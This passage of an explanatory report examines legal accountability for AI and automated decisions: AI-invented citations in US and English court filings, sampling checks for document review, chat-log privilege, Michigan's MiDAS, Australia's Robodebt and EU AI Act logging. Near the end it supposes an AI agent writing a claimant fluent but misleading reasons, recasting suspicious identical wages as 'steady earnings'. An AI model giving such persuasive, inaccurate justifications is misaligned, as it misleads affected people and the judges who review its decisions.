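Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in a federal civil case. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the signer certifies, to the best of their knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, that the factual claims have evidence, and that the filing has no improper purpose such as harassment.

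An honest mistake can still violate Rule 11, because the test is what a reasonable person would have checked before signing. In 1991 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor applied this standard to Business Guides, a publisher of trade directories that had signed court papers accusing a rival of copying ten errors Business Guides had planted. A judge's clerk made an hour of phone calls and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without thinking about what their signature means.

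Rule 11 allows an AI agent to research and write an entire brief, but the person who signs it must still make a reasonable inquiry.

England relies more on the professional codes of barristers and solicitors, which forbid them to mislead the court. In a 2026 interim report, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed an approach close to Rule 11. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in written arguments that name the legal representative who takes professional responsibility for them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*.

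For evidence, however, the council's final report in October recommended that people declare AI use in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The distinction makes sense because a lawyer can't look up what a witness remembers the way they can look up a precedent.

### Invented citations

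The best-known early failure was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents, and a colleague signed the brief because the first lawyer could not practise in that court. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find seven of the cases cited in the brief. When the judge ordered copies, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases and submitted its summaries. The judge called their legal analysis "gibberish", found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

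The High Court set out the English position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases. In the first, a man sought temporary housing from a London council, and his trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

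The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court thought that either she had included fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so inexperienced and others might have failed to supervise her. They referred her to her regulator.

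The court never established where the cases came from, but it could still hold her responsible because a lawyer must check research against an authoritative source, whether it comes from a chatbot, a trainee or an internet search. The signer's duty is unusually easy to enforce because a judge can discover an invented case by looking it up. A police chief, by contrast, needs the original draft to find out which sentences Draft One wrote.

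In the second case, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI tools. The client was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of these was attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application. The High Court also referred this solicitor to his regulator. It warned that in future it would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to prevent such failures, so they may have to answer for a filing along with the person who signs it.

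### The count in late 2026

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and does not think the total is large.

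The fall is probably real, but it may look steeper than it is because some cases are added to the database late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it then held for the whole fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be from earlier quarters. It also depends on somebody noticing the error, and a real case cited for something the court never decided is harder to catch than a case that doesn't exist.

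Most people caught submitting AI hallucinations in court filings are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill, a legal data company, counted on 12 October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, lawyers account for 18 per cent of 100 confirmed or suspected entries in the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

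The median penalty or costs award against American lawyers, among those with a dollar figure, was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case with 23 invented citations and eight invented quotations (Fortune, 2026). The court also objected to the lawyers' attempted correction, which deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them.

Lawyers who delay admitting AI errors tend to fare worse. A federal court asked an Ohio lawyer to provide four cases. She sent 1,395 pages that did not include them, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her. The court fined her $7,500. On 24 November the state's supreme court suspended her indefinitely for this conduct and for neglecting other clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). By contrast, Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation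 Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge fined two lawyers over a brief with invented authorities but did not fine the local lawyer, who took responsibility despite having received the brief at the last minute.

In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case after finding invented and misrepresented precedents. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI, and records a six-month ban on the prosecutor appearing before the supreme court.

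Specialist research software reduces the risk of hallucinations but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Newer versions are probably better. Courts usually do not find out which tool made the errors. The database does not name the tool in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

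Some courts now want a more explicit promise. Florida has changed its rules to require anyone filing a document to verify in it that the authorities cited exist. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring an AI certificate but decided against it. A certificate may remind a hurried lawyer to check, but it adds little to the legal duties under Rule 11. Like a supervisor's signature on a Woods File, it also does not prove that anyone checked.

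### Approving a search without reasons for each document

Before a civil trial, each side must usually give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. Companies once paid large teams of junior lawyers to read the files, or searched them by keyword. Neither method was as reliable as it seemed. A 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron found that lawyers' searches in a lawsuit over a train accident had found about 20 per cent of the relevant documents, when the lawyers believed they had found at least 75 per cent.

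In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve the use of software to find relevant documents for disclosure in a published opinion. The employer had about three million emails. Under its plan, senior lawyers would label a sample as relevant or not, and the software would learn from the labels and score the rest. The lawyers would then correct its choices over several rounds. At the end, they would read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected. England's High Court approved a similar method in 2016.

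A lawyer still signs the response to a discovery request. But Peck pointed out that no lawyer could honestly certify that a search of three million emails was complete, whatever the method. The signer can only vouch for how the search was run and the evidence that it worked.

In document disclosure, nobody has to explain why the software rejected a particular email. The other side in a lawsuit mainly needs most of the relevant emails, and an average error rate can show whether it got them. A lack of explanation would be unacceptable for the bank customer in the first section, who wants to know why the bank closed her account and couldn't learn that from an average error rate.

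### Recall, precision and elusion

Lawyers use three measures to test a search:

- **Recall** is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds.
- **Precision** is the share of the selected documents that are relevant.
- **Elusion** is the share of the rejected documents that are relevant.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents. Its software selects 100,000, and lawyers who read them find that 80,000 are relevant. Precision is therefore 80 per cent. To estimate what the software missed, the lawyers read a random sample of 3,000 from the 900,000 rejected documents and find 30 relevant ones. Elusion in the sample is 30 ÷ 3,000, or 1 per cent. If the whole rejected pile is similar, the software missed about 9,000 documents:

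| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Rejected (estimate) | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |

Recall is 80,000 ÷ 89,000, or about 90 per cent.

Another random sample would probably contain slightly more or fewer than 30 relevant documents, so the lawyers should report a range. The 95 per cent confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.68 to 1.42 per cent, which corresponds to roughly 6,100 to 12,800 missed documents and recall between 86 and 93 per cent. If the lawyers repeated the sampling many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true elusion figure at least 95 per cent of the time.

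Suppose the lawyers read a sample of 299 rejected documents and find none that are relevant. If 1 per cent of the rejected documents were relevant, the chance of drawing 299 irrelevant ones in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95 per cent. The lawyers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that elusion is below 1 per cent. With 298 documents the chance is just over 5 per cent, which is why 299 is the usual minimum.

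An elusion result like this can conceal a very poor search if the party doesn't also report recall. One per cent of 900,000 is 9,000 documents. If the software found 80,000 relevant documents and missed 9,000, recall is about 90 per cent. If it found only 1,000 and missed 9,000, recall is 10 per cent, and the sample of 299 can't rule that out.

The same arithmetic applies to the bank that reworks a random sample of its agent's closed alerts. If it finds no mistakes in 299 alerts, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the agent's closures are wrong. Across a million closed alerts, that could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes.

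### Where sampling fails

A case may depend on one email in which a manager admits the wrongdoing. Recall gives that email the same weight as a lunch invitation that mentions the project. If the software rejects it, a sample of 3,000 from 900,000 documents has a 1 in 300 chance of including it. Lawyers can look for such documents in other ways, for example by reading everything the key people wrote in the critical week, but a good recall figure does not show that they did.

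The calculation also assumes that the lawyers label the sample correctly. Relevance is often a matter of opinion, and the lawyers work for the side that would rather hand over less. If someone with a broader view of relevance had found 60 relevant documents in the sample instead of 30, the estimate of missed documents would double to 18,000 and recall would fall to about 82 per cent. The lawyers should not see how the software classified a document before they label it, because they may just agree with it. The employer in *Da Silva Moore* offered to show the other side the documents it used to train the software, including irrelevant ones but not privileged ones, which let the other side dispute the labels early.

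A party can also cheat by sampling repeatedly. If elusion is really 1 per cent, a sample of 299 will contain no relevant documents about one time in twenty. Someone who draws ten samples has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one such sample to show the court. An opponent therefore needs a log of every sample, including the ones that failed, and the date the software's settings were fixed.

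### Language models as document reviewers

The software in *Da Silva Moore* learned from thousands of labelled examples. A language model can instead follow written instructions like those given to a junior lawyer, and can write a short reason for each choice. In an early test published in 2023, the law firm Sidley Austin gave GPT-4 such instructions and compared its choices with those that lawyers had made on 1,500 documents in a closed case. GPT-4 and the lawyers agreed on most of the documents. Today's models are much stronger, so that result is a poor guide to how well one would do now. The comparison also treats the lawyers' choices as correct, although earlier research gives good reason to doubt the accuracy of human review. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared human reviews with technology-assisted ones on five search tasks. The human reviewers averaged 59 per cent recall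 and 32 per cent precision, against 77 and 85 per cent for the technology-assisted reviews.

A party can test its model on the documents in the case without settling which model is best in general. The calculation above works for any software because it uses only the software's choices and the lawyers' labels. The main new risk is that lawyers rewrite the instructions until the model does well on their sample. They then need a fresh sample to measure its performance, and should keep the final instructions and model version with the results. If the supplier updates the model halfway through the search, a test of the first half is weak evidence of how the model performed on the second.

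The model's written reasons may help a lawyer spot a misunderstanding, such as treating every email from one department as irrelevant. They can't replace the sample, since a model can give a persuasive reason for rejecting an important document.

### Proposed Rule 707

Peck rejected the argument that search software must meet the standard for expert evidence, which governs what a jury may hear at trial. Whether AI output shown to a jury must meet that standard is still an open question. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the tests for expert witnesses when a party presents such output, for example a system's conclusion that two voices match, without calling an expert who can be questioned about it. According to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts or data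 and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. The committee that drafted it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, then decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. According to Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), the Justice Department thought that Rule 702, the existing rule on experts, already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future problem.

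The objection has some merit, because judges can already ask for proof that a method works. It is weaker when no expert testifies, since Rule 702 is written for witnesses and a program is not one. For now, a party that wants to use AI output at trial would be wise to bring error rates from cases like its own and someone who can explain them. (Police reports drafted by AI raise a different question, because an officer adopts the text and can testify.)

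### Are prompts and chat logs private?

A chat log can show who wrote a sentence and what the AI was told, so an opposing party may want it. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. The FBI had seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched the defendant's home. He had created the documents after receiving a grand jury subpoena, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026).

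Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, most strongly when a lawyer prepares or requests it. The defendant had neither protection because he had used a public version of Claude on his own initiative. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against concluding that AI use always waives privilege, because Rakoff applied ordinary principles to particular facts. The result might differ if a lawyer directed the work or the supplier promised confidentiality. Another ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, protected work product prepared with AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*.

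Lawyers have a stronger claim to withhold their own prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT as work product, because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. The plaintiffs, who were authors, had to hand over only the prompts and answers they relied on in their complaint.

Under American federal rules, parties who expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, including logs, even if privilege protects those records from disclosure to an opponent. The duty can also apply to the AI supplier. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The order ended in September 2025.

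A lawyer worried about *Heppner* who deletes every chat as soon as the brief is finished could lose evidence they need later. In *Ayinde*, a senior colleague advised the barrister after the first hearing to delete her list of cases and use a proper legal search engine. She did, and could then no longer show the High Court where the five fake cases had come from. The judges asked her regulator to investigate the deletion and whether anyone could recover the list.

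The law centre's records helped clear its paralegal. An email calling the fake cases "cosmetic errors" had gone out under her name, and the first judge criticised the law centre for it. After the client waived privilege, the centre's internal emails and phone notes showed that the barrister had drafted the email and the paralegal's supervisor had told her to send it. The High Court found that she was not at fault in any way.

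## Automated fraud and debt decisions in Michigan and Australia

Emails and phone notes cleared the paralegal in *Ayinde*, but people whom Michigan accused of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015 often had no comparable records, because the file behind the accusation was not available at their appeal hearings. A computer system called MiDAS had made most of the fraud findings by itself. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients because their average income did not match what they had reported. Both systems applied fixed rules that officials had approved in advance, and neither used a language model.

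### From a wage mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using software called MiDAS in October 2013. A case usually began when a former employer disputed a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between a person's benefits and the wages an employer had reported. MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. The dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), a federal appeal, gives the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would treat her as having earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks in January when she had no job.

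MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored a "no". It also asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. "I needed the money" led to a finding of fraud, while not understanding how to report earnings counted as a mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. If the claimant did not reply in time, MiDAS found fraud by default. The US Department of Labor later concluded that most of the automatic findings were made this way.

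Many people had good reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so it often sent the form to people who had since found work and moved, or to online accounts they no longer checked. The agency did not follow up thousands of letters that came back undelivered.

The agency next sent the claimant three letters in separate envelopes, which may not have reached her. In one, it told her that her actions "indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". In another, it demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo was billed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She had 30 days to protest, after which the agency could take tax refunds and wages. State auditors found that more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on the letters went unanswered.

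The letters explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said that MiDAS had no programming to determine whether anyone had intended to mislead. A court that judges an agency's decision by its stated reasons would have found none for the fraud finding.

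The newspaper Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had earned in each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She won her case after a year and a half. At the time, the agency was spreading other people's wages over 13 weeks.

### Who made the finding?

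MiDAS kept an audit trail. Each case passed through stages such as "pending adjudication" and "issue closed", and the system showed who had moved it, with "batch" meaning the software. The trail proved useful in court when an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. The entries that decided her case were marked "batch" and were seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

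The questionnaires and fraud notices carried the name of the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, under the words "authorized by", according to the federal trial court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises*. Her name had some meaning, because she had the final say over the forms and the process, but it was not evidence that she or anyone else had considered Mendyk's case. Similarly, the acting chairman's name on the humanities grant letters was not evidence that he had chosen the grants.

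Responsibility for the rules was also split between the agency and its contractors. The agency supplied the decision rules, and one contractor, FAST, coded the software. Another contractor, CSG, recommended the averaging but also advised that an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. The agency's former director Stephen Geskey testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell whether he had advised Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both, a question that a dated memo would have settled.

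### How often MiDAS was wrong

The Associated Press (2017) reported that Michigan had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 fraud cases and found that 93 per cent of the automatic decisions it checked were wrong. This is the best-known figure, but the appeal court's dissent notes that others have since questioned it.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed 62,784 fraud cases in which people had not appealed, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part.

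The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, the 85 per cent figure overstates how many debts were false, but not how many fraud accusations were, because intent separates fraud from a mistake and triggered the penalty.

The 44 per cent reversal rate in cases with staff involvement may be the more useful number for anyone planning to have a person check an AI system. Staff could decide a case themselves, but they used the same wage data and rules as the software, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. An earlier update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traced 72 per cent of the reversals in these cases to averaged quarterly wages. The computer-only cases may have been harder or easier, so the gap between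 85 and 44 per cent does not measure how much the staff helped.

### How the Michigan lawsuits ended

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It agreed in a settlement with claimants to suspend collection and review the old cases. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman had protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway before conceding that he had done nothing wrong. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000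 people in January 2024. An earlier ruling had limited the class to those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded most people whose findings were reversed.

Nobody at the agency paid damages in the federal case. The appeals court gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity in 2023 because no earlier case had clearly established that forms and appeal rights like these were inadequate. The judges thought it made no sense to let a program make findings about intent, but added that they would have ruled the same way if staff had carried out every step.

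Better records would probably have exposed MiDAS's errors sooner but not prevented its first fraud findings. An appeal judge who could open the file would have seen an unanswered form and identical weekly wages. The notice to another claimant, Khadija Cole, credited her with exactly $733.45 every week for three months. To prevent the harm, the agency needed a rule that stopped the system from issuing a fraud finding until somebody had entered evidence of intent, which did not exist in most cases.

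### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake over a longer period. Its Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from the tax office, averaged it over the 26 fortnights in a year and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove it wrong, and demanded repayment if they could not.

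Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings.

| In each fortnight on benefits | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
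| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850. The input figures and the arithmetic are all correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount all year. That assumption is least likely to hold for people who move in and out of work.

The worker can clear herself with payslips, if she still has them. The scheme began in 2015 but went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so the government had in effect shifted the duty to keep records onto the people it suspected.

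In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this.

### Legal advice that did not reach the cabinet

In November 2014, before the scheme started, the government's own lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the LSJ, an Australian law journal. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found no evidence that the department passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. But it found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew of the legal objection by March 2015, when a cabinet committee approved the scheme. The proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the objection.

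In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the robodebt scheme. Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice together with newer, favourable advice, and said the old advice concerned a different proposal. According to the Royal Commission, this was false, and the officials deliberately withheld the lawyers' instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that it was false. The acting Ombudsman did not obtain outside legal advice. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the commission found his report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy".

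Other warnings also failed to stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to many tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. Decisions at that level were generally not published, and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where they would have been. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the Solicitor-General also advised against it and the government conceded in court that averaged income alone could not support a debt.

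The government already had the most important record, which was the legal advice. If the cabinet committee had required that advice to accompany the proposal, ministers might well have stopped the scheme, and they could not have said later that nobody told them. A flawless log of each debt would have helped much less, because it would have traced the shop worker's A$5,850 to an average that did not prove the money was owed.

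### Who was responsible for Robodebt

Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. Her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. She found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled by failing to ask obvious questions about the law. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, had done nothing of substance when she learned of the legal doubts. According to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023), Holmes also criticised the departments' in-house lawyers, calling them "compromised".

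Holmes referred six people, including Morrison and Campbell, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corruption, a narrower question than whether they had done their jobs. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

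The government cancelled the debts and refunded what it had collected. It agreed to pay a further A$112 million in the first class action, which Murphy approved in 2021. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence in records that officials had kept from the Ombudsman. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

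### A letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax dispute, raised the more basic question of whether a machine's output counts as a decision. Pintarich owed a large sum plus interest. A tax officer typed details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that the officer did not read before it went out. It contained an agreement to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, inclusive of interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office then told him that he still owed the interest.

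Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so the letter was not a decision and did not bind the tax office.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" because agencies already make many decisions without a person considering each one. He also thought it unfair for an agency to send a letter that looks like a decision and later disown it because of what its officer had or had not been thinking, which the recipient cannot know.

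Kerr's argument is more persuasive, at least for letters that people reasonably rely on. The majority's test could also cause trouble for the government, because if nobody reached a conclusion about a debt, the person who receives the demand can argue that nobody decided she owed it. Parliament has closed this gap in some areas. Australian social security law, for example, lets officials arrange for computers to make decisions and treats those decisions as the department head's own. This settles who is responsible, but it didn't make the debts calculated by averaging income lawful.

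Pintarich needed the officer to read the letter before sending it. Better records would not have helped him, because clearer evidence that the officer had not considered the interest would have strengthened the tax office's case.

The Royal Commission recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions that would require plain-language explanations, a clear route to review, and access to the underlying rules for independent experts. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but it is unclear how close the government is to legislating. From 10 December 2026, a narrower rule in the amended Privacy Act will require agencies and many businesses to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what personal information they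 use. The rule will help researchers and journalists find such systems, but unlike EU law, it does not entitle people to an explanation of decisions about them.

### Would an AI agent have done better?

An AI agent could have avoided some of these errors. It could read a claimant's written explanation, which MiDAS mostly ignored. It could also ask the employer for weekly figures and notice that a job began in March. But it would help only if officials let it leave a case undecided. An agent instructed to treat silence as fraud would produce the same false findings as MiDAS, perhaps faster.

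When a fixed rule is wrong, anyone who reads it can see the mistake, and the agency can then search for every case it affected. Australia could therefore cancel its income-averaged debts as a group. An AI agent, however, may judge two nearly identical cases differently, so finding one error does not identify the rest. The agency would have to sample the agent's decisions, as lawyers do with rejected documents, and keep what the agent read in each case.

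A language model's reasons would also look more convincing than those MiDAS gave. MiDAS used the same stock sentence for everyone, which strongly suggested that nobody had considered intent. A language model could write each claimant a fluent paragraph about why she must have known what she was doing, and describe Cole's suspiciously regular $733.45 as "steady earnings throughout the spring". An appeal judge would have to check the wage data itself. The judge would also need the agent's instructions, for much the same reason that the Ombudsman needed the instructions behind the 2014 legal advice.

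*Pintarich* would matter more with AI agents, because they can negotiate. Suppose a tax office's agent agrees to waive a taxpayer's interest. On the majority's reasoning, the office could argue that no official decided to waive anything, and a complete log of the conversation would support that argument. To avoid this, the law or the office would have to state beforehand which of the agent's promises the office must honour, and up to what amount.

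## European Union rules on logs, human oversight and explanation

In the European Union, people can already demand an explanation of some automated decisions under data protection law. Under Australia's new privacy rule, people will learn that an agency automates certain decisions, but not why it decided against them. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will also require many public authorities and companies to keep logs of their AI systems and have people oversee those systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or later.

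The act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some of these are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The rest have uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, facial recognition and several kinds of police work. A system's provider develops it or places it on the market, and its deployer uses it.

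Suppose police in Valencia investigate a shop robbery in early 2028, using a facial recognition system that came onto the market that January. They compare a still from the shop's camera with a database of custody photographs, and the software returns a likely match, a man named Vidal. Under the act, this is remote biometric identification, because the software identifies a person from a database without his active participation. (The act bans police from scanning faces live in public places, with narrow exceptions.)

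### What the log has to contain

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help to identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They should also let the provider monitor the system after selling it and the deployer monitor it in use.

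These purposes do not include explaining a particular decision to the person it affects, so a log can comply with Article 12 and still not be enough to answer Vidal's lawyer. For most high-risk systems, including AI agents, the provider also has to work out which events to record.

Remote biometric identification is the exception, because its logs must contain four items. In Valencia, the log would have to show when the search started and ended, which database the software searched, which still image produced the match, and who verified the result. It could omit the strength of the match, the second-closest match and the software version.

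AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests a fuller log in its guide to record-keeping. Its sample log, for a system that records attendance at work, adds the confidence of each identification, the camera, the place and purpose, and any software updates that might affect the result. If the log showed a confidence of 62 per cent instead of 98, Vidal's lawyer could use it to challenge the match. If an update turned out to be faulty, the police could use the software version to find other doubtful matches. AESIA also recommends protecting records against unauthorised changes, which Article 12 does not mention.

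The log must include the input only if the search produced a match. If the robber was in the database and the software missed him, the log need not contain the still. An auditor could therefore count false matches from the log, but not missed matches. To measure missed matches, the police would need a separate test with photographs of people whose identity they already know.

### Who keeps the log, and who can see it

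Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The police will normally control the logs if the system runs on police servers, but the supplier may control them if it runs in the supplier's cloud. The contract should therefore specify who keeps which logs and what happens to them when the contract ends. Banks keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

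The European Commission's *Article 26* also contains rules for police who search recorded images. The Valencia police do not need permission for their first search, because it aims to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the robbery. But if they then search footage from the city's railway stations for Vidal's face, they must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a court, or to an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. If it is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. This check is more independent than the FBI's, where the bureau's own lawyers approve searches about Americans.

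The police must record every use, including the first search, in the police file and show the entry to the data protection authority on request. They must not make a decision with adverse legal effects on Vidal based solely on the match.

The police can leave sensitive operational data out of both the file entries they disclose and their annual reports. They also do not have to share such data with the provider, so the company best placed to correct a recurring error may never hear about it.

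### Oversight without approval of every output

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. It does not require them to approve each output. The AI Act would allow a benefits office to let a system decide claims alone, provided that trained staff with the authority to intervene oversaw it, but data protection law is stricter on this point.

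The deployer also has to show that this oversight is real. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they can decide, what should prompt them to intervene, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It warns that an organisational chart is not enough. The director's name on Michigan's fraud notices would not provide this evidence either.

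For biometric matches, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. Recital 73 of the act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It also allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The officer who ran the search in Valencia could therefore do the first check and a colleague the second. Two names in the log would not prove that the checks were separate, because the officer could have told the colleague the result before the second check.

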